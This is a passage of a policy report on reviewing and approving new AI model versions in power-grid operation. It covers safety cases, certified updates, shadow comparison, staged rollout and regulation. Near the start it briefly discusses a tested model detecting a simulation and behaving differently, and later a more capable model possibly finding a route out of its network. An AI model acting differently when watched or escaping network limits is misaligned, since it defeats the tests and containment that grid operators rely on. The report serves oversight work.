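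A test can also overstate the risk, since a model that detects the simulation may attack because nothing real is at stake. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. The 29.2% could therefore overstate or understate what Astra would do outside a test.

A language model used as a grid assistant could easily detect that it is being tested. Researchers often use a few standard networks, such as those on which Argonne tested GridMind, and the model may have trained on the many published papers that include them. A test with a familiar 118-point network and a storm that begins exactly on the hour doesn't look much like an ordinary day on a real grid. The problem hardly arises for a numerical forecaster, which has no representation of being tested and produces the same output for the same inputs wherever they come from.

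### When the vendor decides

A vendor that hosts a model usually decides when to change or retire a version. Many vendors offer dated versions that stay fixed for a time, alongside a general product name that they can later point to a newer version. An operator that connects to the general name may switch versions overnight without doing anything.

Staying on a dated version of the model postpones the problem until the vendor retires that version. With 13 weeks' notice, the operator could run the replacement alongside the old version and, at 500 recommendations a week, test it on 6,500. Even if all of them were sound, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1 in 2,200, and the trial would have covered only one season. If the replacement did badly in week 12, the operator would have a week to find another vendor, go back to working without the assistant, or accept a version it had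 reason to distrust.

Counting negative flips requires both versions' answers to the same cases, so after the old version is retired, engineers can also count them only on cases for which someone saved its answers. Even before then, engineers who can access a model only over the internet can't use the signals that Sheng and Lu tested, because those signals come from inside the model and the vendor doesn't expose them.

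A hosted service can change while its model's weights stay the same. OpenAI says it can make Astra refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Control-room engineers routinely ask which single line, if lost, would overload the rest of the network, and a saboteur would ask the same question. If a vendor tightened its filters after an attack elsewhere, an assistant that answered this question on Monday might refuse it on Tuesday. Tuesday's assistant is a new version if the definition of a model version includes settings, but the operator might not learn of the change until a dispatcher needed the answer.

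## Ways to approve a new version without repeating the whole review

If a full review takes six months and the vendor replaces its model every six months, reviewers finish just as the vendor retires the version they studied. The utility could refuse updates and accept model drift, or install new versions without review. Engineers and regulators have developed several procedures between these extremes. Each reuses some of the evidence about the old version, so reviewers need a good reason to think it also applies to the new one.

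### Renewing only the claims that a change affects

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers usually divide it into smaller claims. When part of the system changes, they can identify the claims that relied on that part, renew those and keep the rest. They call this change-impact analysis, and developers of conventional aircraft software have long had to do it.

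A safety case for an assistant that checks maintenance requests might contain five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | If the data feed changes | If the language model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current grid data reach the assistant within five seconds | Timing tests | Renew | Keep |
| The assistant finds at least 99% of conflicts between jobs | Tests on 10,000 past requests | Repeat on a sample | Renew |
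| Staff catch most of its mistakes | A trial with dispatchers | Keep | Renew |
| The assistant can't send switching commands | Tests of its permissions and network | Renew | Renew |
| The control room can work without the assistant | Withdrawal drills | Keep | Keep in part |

The method saves a lot of work when only the data feed changes. When the vendor replaces the whole language model, only the results of the timing tests and some of the drills still apply. Even the fourth claim needs new tests, because a more capable model might find a route out of the network that the old one missed. The drills still show that staff can do the work unaided, but not that they would notice when the new model fails.

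Engineers can reuse the test cases and pass marks for a new version, but not the old results. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives an example of a claim about a model that found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%. The method turns these counts into a belief of 0.9558 that the claim is true, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008, which is low because the sample is large. If someone installed a different model, the uncertainty would go back to 1 until engineers repeated the test.

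Fine-tuning can weaken unrelated safety behaviour even when the new data are harmless, according to several studies cited in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). Reviewers therefore need to recheck every claim about a model's behaviour after any change to its weights, even if the model was only fine-tuned and not replaced.

But the safety case can rely less on the model. Zheng and colleagues recommend a written contract between a learned component and the rest of the system. It states what the component may assume about its inputs and the conditions its outputs must meet. For the maintenance assistant, the contract could require every recommendation to name a real line and include a result from the approved power-flow program. A simple program can check this for any model version, but it can't check whether the assistant has overlooked a conflict,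 so that claim still depends on the model. Zheng and colleagues also expect engineers to revise the contract as the model and its conditions change.

Change-impact analysis fails when people misjudge what depends on a change. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing raised the limit on how far an automatic system could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Although this changed only a setting, it affected claims about sensor failures, pilots' reactions and the force needed to correct the aircraft. The system later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2019 an international panel found that different groups at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had received information about the system in fragments, which made its implications hard to recognise.

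### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

A different approach restricts the update itself, so that it can't damage performance that engineers want to keep. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. It has four steps:

1. Engineers state a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on the old task.
2. A program gives each weight an allowed range around its present value and calculates the worst result that any combination of weights within those ranges could produce.
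3. It widens the ranges as far as it can while even the worst result still meets the requirement.
4. Engineers train the model on new data, and the program moves any weight that leaves its range back to the edge.

The small load forecaster from earlier, 20,000 + w × |T − 18|, shows the method's benefit and its drawback. With w at 300, its forecast for a 36-degree day was right. Suppose engineers require that forecast to stay within 500 megawatts of its present value. Then w must stay between about 272 and 328. New data on electric heating would push w up to 400, but the program stops it at 328. The summer forecast stays within its limit, but the forecast for a freezing day is still about 1,300 megawatts too low. If the model had separate weights for hot and cold weather, the winter weight could change freely. The method therefore works best when different weights control different behaviors.

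Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found a similar drawback in an experiment on handwritten digits. The network learned one pair of digits and then a second pair within the certified ranges. With the basic method, it reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used a sample of the future data to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze. A utility that knew which heaters its customers would buy could do something similar, but utilities often learn about a change only from their forecasting errors.

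The largest network the researchers certified in full was small, with two convolutional layers, a final layer and at most tens of thousands of weights. For a larger image network and for language models, they froze the main model and certified only a small classifier that used its output. One such classifier detected hate speech from text that an OpenAI model had converted into 3,072 numbers, so it needed only about 6,000 weights. The updated classifiers often did about as well on new data as those trained by a standard method without guarantees, and they kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the old task. The method required modest computing time. In one comparison, training on two tasks involving digits took 43 seconds with the method and 16 without it.

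This method is hard to use on large models mainly because the calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic as a network gets deeper. The allowed ranges for the early layers can shrink until those layers are effectively frozen. The method also can't certify a replacement model with a different design, because there are no old weights to stay close to. With more research, it could be practical for a forecaster the size of ERCOT's, but it isn't practical for a vendor's next language model.

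The guarantee also depends on the test data. If engineers estimate accuracy from N independent cases and want 95% confidence, the method requires a safety margin of

√(ln 20 / 2N)

The margin is 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 cases, but 12 with 100. The model would therefore have to score at least 97% on 100 storm cases to guarantee 85% accuracy in storms. Even this assumes that the cases are independent, and a hundred hours from the same three storms are not independent cases.

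Related work covers some of the gaps. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies certified ranges to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which are closer to an AI that sets voltages, but it guarantees safety only on the task the controller learned first. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives statistical guarantees for language models that judge whether content is safe, after small fine-tuning updates. The tightness of these guarantees depended more on the complexity of the update than on the size of the model, which is encouraging, but they hold only for data like those used for certification.

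A vendor could also prove that a new version differs from the approved one only in a permitted way. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes such proofs, which do not reveal the model's weights. They would help a utility that suspects an unannounced replacement, but they would not show that the update is safe.

### Counting the old version's safe record

A utility might have a record of 3,000 harmless recommendations from the old version and good reason to believe that the new one is no worse. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, earlier experience counts only if it comes from an identical system used in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, argue that this rule wastes relevant evidence, and they calculate how much of it can count.

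Engineers must first state two beliefs and justify them. One is the probability θ that each version meets a strict goal, a harm rate of ε or less. The other is the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The method then considers every pattern of harm rates that fits these beliefs and takes the most pessimistic. If the old version has completed a uses without harm and the new one b, the engineers' confidence that the new version's harm rate is at most p is at least

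A / (A + B + C)

where

- A = (φ + θ − 1) × (1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ
- B = (1 − φ) × (1 − p)ᵇ
- C = (φ − θ) × (1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ

This version of the formula applies when φ is greater than θ and a harm rate of zero is possible.

Suppose engineers want 95% confidence that a new assistant makes a harmful recommendation at most once in 1,000 uses. They are 90% confident that each version meets a goal of 1 in 100,000, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse. If they ignored the old version, they would need 755 harmless recommendations from the new one. The old record changes this number as follows:

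| Harmless recommendations from the old version | Harmless recommendations needed from the new version |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 439 |
| 3,000 | 192 |
| 30,000 | 416 |
| 100,000 | 1,122 |

With 3,000 old recommendations, the new version needs about a quarter as many trials. But beyond about 4,600, more good evidence about the old version makes the result worse. This happens because the engineers allowed a 5% chance that the new version is worse, without saying in which cases. In the most pessimistic case, the old version was perfect and the new one is bad. A very long safe record makes it more likely that the old version was perfect, and so makes this case more likely too.

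Engineers can avoid this problem if they can justify a stronger belief, that the new version is probably no worse however good the old one was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. Unless the monitor itself causes trouble, the new system can fail only in cases where the old one also failed. As the old record grows, the confidence the engineers can claim approaches

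φ(1 − ε)ᵇ / [φ(1 − ε)ᵇ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵇ]

If φ is 95%, this is 95% before the new version has made any recommendations. If φ is only 90%, the engineers still need 755 new recommendations, however long the old record is. The old record therefore helps only if they are more confident in the change than they would be in the new version by itself.

That condition is hard to meet for a new language model. Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ on how often similar changes have made systems worse. Average accuracy rose in five of the six language-model updates from Sheng and Lu described earlier and fell in the other, which would put φ at about 83%. In the example above, any φ below 90% would save no trials. The sample is also tiny, and exam accuracy isn't the same as safety in a control room. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that reusing data from earlier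 versions of machine-learning software is probably infeasible because engineers can't explain how the models work.

The approach is more promising when the surroundings change but the software stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving vehicle that moves from winter to easier summer conditions. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, so evidence can lose most of its value even when the new conditions are probably easier. This is only an illustration, since they omit the proof and leave software updates to future work. A grid operator going from summer into winter could not make the same argument.

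### How medicine, nuclear power and aviation handle changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve specified future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. A manufacturer's change plan agreed in advance has three parts:

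- The planned modifications describe exactly what may change.
- The test protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

If a later version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps non-specialist health workers take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications.

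A similar plan would suit a small battery forecaster. It could let staff refit the model every three months on newer data, without changing its inputs or use. A new version would have to match the old one's average error and do no worse on the 30 most difficult days on record. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues see their certified updates as a possible way to meet requirements like the FDA's. A plan can't sensibly include replacing the language model with whatever the vendor releases next, because nobody can describe that change or assess its effects beforehand.

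Under a screening rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the owner of a US nuclear plant decides whether a change needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The owner must get approval first if the change alters the technical specifications in the plant's licence or meets any of eight criteria. Four criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of accidents and malfunctions already in the plant's safety analysis. Two cover changes that could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. The other two concern the limits on barriers that contain radioactive material, and changes to the methods of analysis. The owner keeps a written evaluation of changes made without approval and reports them at least every two years. The criteria date from 1999, and a May 2025 executive order gave the NRC 18 months to revise its regulations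 as a whole.

Applied to AI, the criterion about different results would help catch new kinds of errors that a better average score can hide. If the old assistant sometimes missed a conflict but the new one sometimes invents a power-flow result, the malfunction has a different result. The change should then go to the regulator, even if the new assistant makes fewer errors overall.

The rule's weakness is that the owner judges its own change. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011, and decided that most of the design changes did not need prior approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspectors found that vibration had worn many tubes unusually fast. Edison never restarted the plant and announced its permanent closure in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency's inspectors had missed a chance to find weaknesses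 in Edison's evaluation. The new generators did the same job as the old ones but could fail in a way the old ones had not, which is also the main worry about a new language model.

Aviation authorities have so far concentrated on models that stop learning before approval. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and starts with learned AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its 2024 guidance to models trained beforehand and then frozen. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed proposals. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xa, which is approved but is not a neural network, follows the same principle. Its developers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored the results in fixed tables.

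When a manufacturer retrains a frozen model, it changes the approved design and needs approval for the change. Freezing a model makes it clear which version is in use but doesn't prevent drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions change. Drift is a bigger problem for a power grid, which keeps changing, than for aircraft, which face the same physics every year. Freezing therefore suits a battery's voltage control better than a load forecast.

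### Comparing versions on live data

In a shadow comparison, the old version stays in service while the new one processes the same inputs without its outputs being used. Experts can concentrate on the cases where the versions disagree. In the earlier example of 10,000 maintenance requests, the new version fixed 200 errors and introduced 100, so about 300 cases would show most of what had changed. The experts would still miss any case where both versions made the same error, so they also need to check a random sample of the cases where the versions agree.

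*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) provides a formula for deciding whether such a difference could be luck. It calculates cautious lower estimates of two quantities: how often only one version is right (d), and the share of those cases that the new version wins (q). The improvement is then at least

(2q − 1) × d

In this example, the observed values of 3% for d and 67% for q give a rise in accuracy of one percentage point. The cautious values are about 2.6% and 60%, so engineers can be at least 95% confident that accuracy rose by about half a point or more. This result covers only average accuracy, so they should repeat the calculation for storms and other important conditions, though those samples will often be too small to give a clear answer.

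Reusing the same cases for many updates also makes it more likely that one will pass without being better than the old version. If a vendor tries 20 such candidates and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, one will pass on average. Engineers can demand stronger evidence from each candidate or keep some cases hidden from the vendor. Live requests are useful because nobody has trained on them yet, and they give a language model fewer clues that it is being tested.

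For models that predict physical processes, a program can do the comparison automatically. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, tested such a program in a simulation of metal 3D printing. It detected when the process had changed, retrained a small part of the model, and installed the update only if a statistical test showed better predictions. The test compared the two models over blocks of consecutive measurements, because errors close together in time tend to be similar. In the simulation, the controller followed its target more closely and broke fewer limits than the alternatives. Waiting for reliable evidence delays the response to a change, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so on a grid a heatwave could end before the test had enough data.

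Like any shadow running, these comparisons don't show how staff and the grid will respond to the new version. To learn that, the utility has to put it into use somewhere.

### Staged release, rollback and the CrowdStrike update

In a staged release, a few sites use the new version first, and the rest follow only if no serious problem appears. This is a very good way to catch frequent, visible faults but a poor way to catch rare ones. Suppose a vendor first sends an update to two of 140 control rooms for four weeks. If each room receives 500 recommendations a week, the trial would cover 4,000. An obvious harmful error that occurred once in 500 recommendations would almost certainly appear during the trial, but one that occurred once in 10,000 would have only a 33% chance of appearing.

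The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 shows what can happen without a staged release. The update was a configuration file, not an AI model, and it described suspicious activity to the company's security software. The file relied on a 21st item of data, but the software supplied only 20, so Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing item. CrowdStrike released the file to all its customers' online Windows computers at once and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of its customers' computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed.

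CrowdStrike had safeguards for new versions of its main software, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent configuration files by a separate route that this choice didn't cover. It also relied on an automatic checker that had its own fault, and on the success of similar files released since March, which had not tested the 21st item. A grid operator could make both mistakes with an AI assistant, by introducing new models in stages but not new instructions, and by treating earlier successful updates as evidence about a new one that uses a different function.

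The failure also showed the limits of rollback (returning to the old version). Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of those that had crashed could no longer start properly to receive a correction. Staff had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. A control room therefore needs a way to restore the old version, or switch the AI off, that doesn't depend on the new version working. It also has to keep the old version ready, which may be impossible if the vendor hosts the model and has retired it.

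Rollback can't undo actions the AI has already taken. If a new version has approved two conflicting maintenance jobs, restoring the old version won't bring the lines back into service. Operators should also set the conditions for rollback in advance, such as one unsafe recommendation that staff failed to catch or twice the usual number of corrections in a week. Otherwise engineers have to decide whether to roll back while the vendor is assuring them that a fix is almost ready.

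Some of the approval process can be automated. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of controls for AI in use and describes software that blocks an update that misses a safety threshold or lacks a record of its origin. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them under realistic working conditions, so a utility should test such a control with a deliberately faulty update before relying on it.

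### Which changes need a full review

The choice of method depends on what has changed and what the AI is allowed to do.

| Change | Methods that can be enough | When a full review is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a small forecaster on newer data | A change plan agreed in advance and a comparison on stored cases | The update fails a pass mark, or the model gets new inputs or a new use |
| Retraining a learned controller | A certified update if the model is small enough, or simulator tests behind an unchanged, verified limit | The limit, the monitor or the simple controller also changes |
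| Adding an independent check | The old safe record and tests of the check itself | The check could cause harm by blocking a necessary action |
| Changing an instruction or setting | Renewal of the affected claims, shadow comparison and staged release | The change affects which hazards the AI looks for or reports |
| Fine-tuning a language model that only advises | Fresh results on the old test cases, shadow comparison and staged release | The vendor can't say what changed, or staff can't check the advice |
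| Replacing a whole language model | None of them alone | Always, for every claim about its behaviour and how staff use it |
| Giving the AI permission to act | None | Always, even if the model stays the same |

A full review of a new language model must include new trials with dispatchers, which take the most time, but it need not cover the relays or the data feed again. If the vendor gives 13 weeks' notice and the review takes 26, the control room will have to work without the assistant for three months or use a version that nobody has finished reviewing. The withdrawal drills should show in advance whether the control room can realistically work without the assistant for that long.

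Small changes can also add up to a large one. If each update may raise the error rate by up to 1% compared with its predecessor, 20 updates could raise it by 22% without any of them failing the test. Engineers can prevent this by comparing every new version with both its predecessor and the last version that had a full review. They therefore need to keep the fully reviewed version, or at least its answers to a fixed set of cases, long after it has left service.

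## What power-sector oversight checks now, and what it would need to check

Utilities that keep the last fully reviewed version of an AI system and compare every update with it usually do so by choice. Power regulators have rules on who may log in to a control-room computer, how utilities train dispatchers and which failures a network must survive, but hardly any of these rules mention AI. They apply to an AI system only if they already cover the equipment it runs on or the job it does.

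### What NERC's standards cover

NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and six regional bodies help enforce them. As of October 2026, no NERC standard deals specifically with AI used to run the grid.

Recent work on AI and the grid concerns data centres as electricity customers. In a July order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC gave NERC until 31 December to file standards for "computational loads", because these had caused or worsened several grid disturbances. PJM (2026) reproduces a draft definition that covers sites used mainly for AI training and deployment, cryptocurrency mining or other computing. A data centre could meet all the resulting rules even if a model running inside it gave a control room bad advice.

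The existing rule that comes closest to covering new model versions is CIP-010, NERC's standard on changes to control-system computers. Under the version in force, CIP-010-4, a utility must record the software and version numbers on each covered computer, and authorise and document changes. A new model installed on one of these computers would normally count as changed software. But the required checks concern cyber security, such as whether the change opened a network port, and do not require the utility to assess whether the new model gives worse advice than the old one.

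The next version of the standard, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, is less strict. A utility must authorise a change only if it alters the behaviour of a cyber security control, and the utility itself defines which changes do. This makes sense for virtual computers, which staff create and delete all the time, but for AI it could remove one of the few records of which version was running. FERC (2026) approved the new version in March 2026. It takes effect in mid-2028, though utilities may adopt it from November 2026. IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, gives the effective date as 1 July 2028.

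| Duty in CIP-010-5 | Where it applies | What a reviewer would learn about a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise changes to security controls and check the controls afterwards | High- and medium-impact systems, and other devices on their protected networks | Whether the update weakened a security control |
| Test those changes before or during installation | High-impact systems only | The same, but earlier |
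| Verify the software's source and integrity, where the supplier makes this possible | High- and medium-impact systems, but not the other devices on their networks | Whether the file is the one the vendor issued |
| Look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days | High-impact systems and other devices on their networks | Whether someone changed security settings without permission |

If a utility installs an AI adviser on a computer that shares a protected network with the control system but isn't part of the control system, it would have to check any security controls that a new version altered. This standard wouldn't require the utility to test the version before installing it or verify where it came from. An adviser on the vendor's own computers could fall outside the standard. NERC's cyber standards mainly cover systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes,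 and Alrich's point about pure advice is based on this limit.

NERC knows that its coverage has gaps. Its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) finds that most of the operational technology that runs the grid now lies outside the high- and medium-impact categories. The roadmap recommends stronger log-in checks, better basic security and faster work on rules for cloud services, but its main recommendations include no standard for mistakes made by AI. In the risk ranking from NERC's industry survey, reproduced by Texas RE (2026), one of the regional bodies, "Targeting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools and Capabilities" came 18th and "Regulatory lag" came 20th. The AI item covers attacks on AI, not ordinary errors.

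The work on cloud standards could matter most for hosted models. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of more flexible standards that would run alongside the current ones and suit systems operated by third parties. The series could include a requirement to report model changes, but NERC is still exploring the idea.

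### State commissions and Arizona's inquiry

State commissions regulate most local distribution, where AI already controls some buildings and batteries. According to Mondaq (2026), no state commission had issued formal guidance on utilities' operational use of AI as of August 2026. Only the Arizona Corporation Commission had opened a formal inquiry (docket AU-00000A-26-0060). The commission asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October 2026.

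Those questions are a sensible start, since forecasting is the most established use. But a utility could answer them fully without mentioning an AI that controls equipment or how often its models change. The commission could also ask which model version each function uses, who can change it, and how long the utility could operate without it.

### When the EU treats grid AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended as a "safety component" in the management and operation of electricity supply. A safety component performs a safety function, or its failure endangers people or property. One of the Act's explanatory recitals adds that such components directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Pinsent Masons' *AI will transform the energy industry in time* describes the high-risk category more broadly, as AI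 in critical infrastructure such as energy.

An AI that disconnects an overheating transformer would probably count as a safety component, while a billing chatbot wouldn't. A load forecaster is harder to classify. A bad forecast can contribute to a power cut, but the forecaster doesn't directly protect anything, and the grid can't run properly without a forecast. On a literal reading of the recital, the more a grid depends on an AI to operate normally, the weaker the case that the AI is a safety component. So the Act could leave out some of the systems that would be hardest to withdraw.

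The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must assess it against the Act's requirements before sale or use. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee it in that assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must assess the system again after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

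This resembles the change plans that the US medical regulator approves, but the provider of AI for electricity supply normally carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body approves the planned changes. A vague plan might cover almost any retraining until an authority challenged it. A utility can become the provider, with all a provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

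None of these duties applies to grid AI yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In Great Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem considers existing law sufficient and prefers guidance, according to Pinsent Masons.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

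The most detailed official advice on AI in operational technology comes from CISA and ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies, which published four principles on 3 December 2025:

1. **Understand AI.** Staff should learn how AI can fail, and keep the manual skills they would need without it.
2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Companies should first ask whether an established tool would do the job, then settle data protection and the vendor's role by contract.
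3. **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** Companies should assign responsibility, test on non-production equipment first, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.
4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** Companies should list their AI components and whatever relies on them, log inputs and outputs, and plan how to bypass or replace a failed system.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that an AI can give improper advice, and want operators to control when AI features are on.

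The agencies state in the guidance that all of this is voluntary. The guidance also contains little about new model versions. The agencies tell operators to update models regularly and validate them, but don't specify how much of an earlier review to repeat for each update.

### Ten checks that the two problems call for

Dependence and changing versions suggest ten checks. Existing rules cover parts of most of them.

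Oversight would first need **an inventory of functions and versions**, because reviewers can't assess a change without knowing what was running before. The inventory should record the model weights, instructions, tools, settings, supplier and fallback for each AI function. CIP-010-4 covers part of this for installed software. NERC's regional auditors could check the inventory for the bulk power system, and state commissions could check it for local networks. An auditor could test the inventory by picking five recommendations from the past month and asking which version produced each. A utility with 40 AI functions might need 40 staff-days to compile the inventory, and much less time to maintain it.

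FERC estimated that a different cyber standard, CIP-003-11, would cost a small company $33,938, made up of $19,000 in one-time costs and $14,938 in paperwork over three years. If all 1,673 affected US companies paid that much, the total would be about $57 million. An AI inventory could cost more or less, but the estimate suggests that record-keeping is affordable.

**Limits on the AI's authority** should be tested as well as written into policy. NERC's rules on network access and user accounts already restrict what software can reach. Engineers should use the AI's account on a test system to try a forbidden command and confirm that the equipment rejects it. This might take two days per function and should be repeated after any change in permissions. Auditors should also check how people use the AI's advice. If dispatchers approve 98% of recommendations within five seconds, the AI has more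 authority than the term "adviser" suggests.

**Measuring how well operators can run the grid without the AI** is the most expensive check. NERC requires an annual test of backup control arrangements, including at least two hours of backup operation, but the backup centre may use the same AI. NERC also requires a monitor that warns operators when their alarm software fails, which FirstEnergy's operators did not have in 2003. No similar rule covers an AI adviser that keeps answering from old data. Regional auditors could observe drills in which dispatchers work without the AI, which might take two days a year for each of 20 dispatchers.

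Keeping staff and power plants in reserve costs far more than the drills. At $50 per kilowatt a year, keeping a 900-megawatt plant available would cost $45 million a year. A regulator that requires such a reserve has to let the operator recover the money from customers. The regulator could instead accept a second, independent forecasting model as the fallback, if tests showed that the two models rarely fail in the same weather.

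An auditor who visits one utility at a time can't see the risk from **shared suppliers**. NERC's supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires each utility to manage its own cyber security risks from vendors, but nobody has a duty to find out whether neighbouring utilities' forecasts all come from one model. NERC could find out with little extra work by combining the inventories, provided they also name the company whose model the vendor builds on. Financial regulators in the EU already collect registers of banks' technology contracts and use them to identify critical suppliers.

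**Notice and classification of changes** depend largely on contracts. CIP-013 covers notice of vendors' security incidents and known weaknesses, but not of changes in how a model answers. The software-source rule in CIP-010-5 doesn't oblige utilities to renegotiate existing contracts, and NERC excludes contract terms and vendor performance from the rule's scope. A new rule could require future contracts to include advance notice and a version label on every answer. The utility would classify each change, and auditors would classify a random sample again, because owners can misjudge their own changes, as happened at the San Onofre nuclear plant.

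**The evidence required for each class** should rise with the AI's authority and the size of the change. The notice periods below are one possible scheme:

| Change | Notice to the regulator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refit of a small forecaster under a change plan agreed in advance | Yearly list | The plan's tests and pass marks |
| New instruction or setting for an adviser | Within 30 days | Renewal of the affected claims, with a shadow comparison |
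| Fine-tuned language model that only advises | 30 days before use | Repeated tests, with negative flips counted separately for storms and faults |
| Replacement language model that only advises | 90 days before use | Full review of its behaviour, including a trial with dispatchers |
| Any new permission to act | Approval before use | Full review, tests of the limits and a withdrawal drill |
| Urgent security fix | Within 24 hours after installation | A short test first, then the rest while the AI has less authority |

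No power-sector rule currently sets evidence requirements this way. The work in each of the first two rows should take a few staff-days, while replacing a language model might take 60. The vendor could supply some of the test results, but the utility or an independent laboratory should choose the cases.

**Time to roll back** is the time it takes to switch the AI off plus the time it takes to restore the old version. NERC already requires recovery plans for important control systems and regular tests of those plans. An auditor could time both steps during a withdrawal drill at little extra cost. For a hosted model, the main cost is whatever the vendor charges to keep the old version available.

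**Near-miss reports** would cover unsafe advice that did no harm. NERC's event reports cover serious events, such as large losses of supply, and the AI Act's reporting duty covers serious incidents. A bad recommendation that a dispatcher rejects would normally appear in neither. If 140 control rooms each filed one report a month, and each report took half an hour to write, the national total would be 840 hours a year. NERC could publish the results without company names. Companies would report more if reporting didn't lead to fines, and NERC's penalty guidelines already take self-reporting into account, as Mondaq notes.

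Conditions for wider use should be set before a trial starts, so that a good first summer isn't enough to justify expansion. They could include a minimum number of separate storms and a maximum rate of unsafe recommendations. State commissions could attach these conditions when they approve a utility's spending. Such conditions delay adoption. If a tool saves each control room $2 million a year, making ten rooms wait a year costs $20 million, and a commission should weigh that against the risk the extra year would reveal.

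**The power to order withdrawal** partly exists. Reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across wide areas, can instruct operators in real time, and NERC can issue urgent directives. Under the AI Act, national authorities will be able to order a non-compliant high-risk system off the market. But an order to switch off an AI that replaced a closed power station could cause power cuts. Regulators therefore need milder options too, such as removing a permission, restoring an earlier version or stopping further rollout. These powers impose little burden until regulators use them, and the disruption then depends on how well the operator can work without the AI.

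Another list, the AAIGF-E framework published in the journal *Smart Cities* in 2026, has 111 controls. A longer list makes omissions less likely but takes longer to repeat. If each control took half a day to document, a complete review would take about 56 staff-days. If a quarter of the controls depended on the model, each new version would require about 14 more. For models that change, a list of any length is useful only if it specifies which changes require a control to be checked again.

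### A vendor replaces the adviser and lets it issue orders

Suppose a transmission operator uses a hosted language model to recommend switching plans, which list the steps staff follow to take equipment out of service and return it. The system handles 60 plans a day. The vendor gives 13 weeks' notice that a new model will replace the old one, and that the new product can send switching orders directly to substations.

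The US cyber standards would require far more review of the new permission than of the new model. The permission requires a route into the protected network, so the operator would have to authorise it as a change to access controls. It would also let the adviser affect the grid within 15 minutes, so the adviser would probably become a covered system and need a vulnerability assessment first. If the vendor replaced the model without adding the permission, the standards might not require the operator to do anything.

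In the EU, the permission might turn an ordinary adviser into a high-risk one, depending on whether the adviser counts as a safety component. The duties for high-risk systems wouldn't apply before December 2027.

With the ten checks, the operator first consults its inventory, which lists the product as able to give advice but not to act. It treats the update as two changes, one of which is a permission that needs approval, and blocks that permission. An engineer confirms on a test system that the new product can't send an order.

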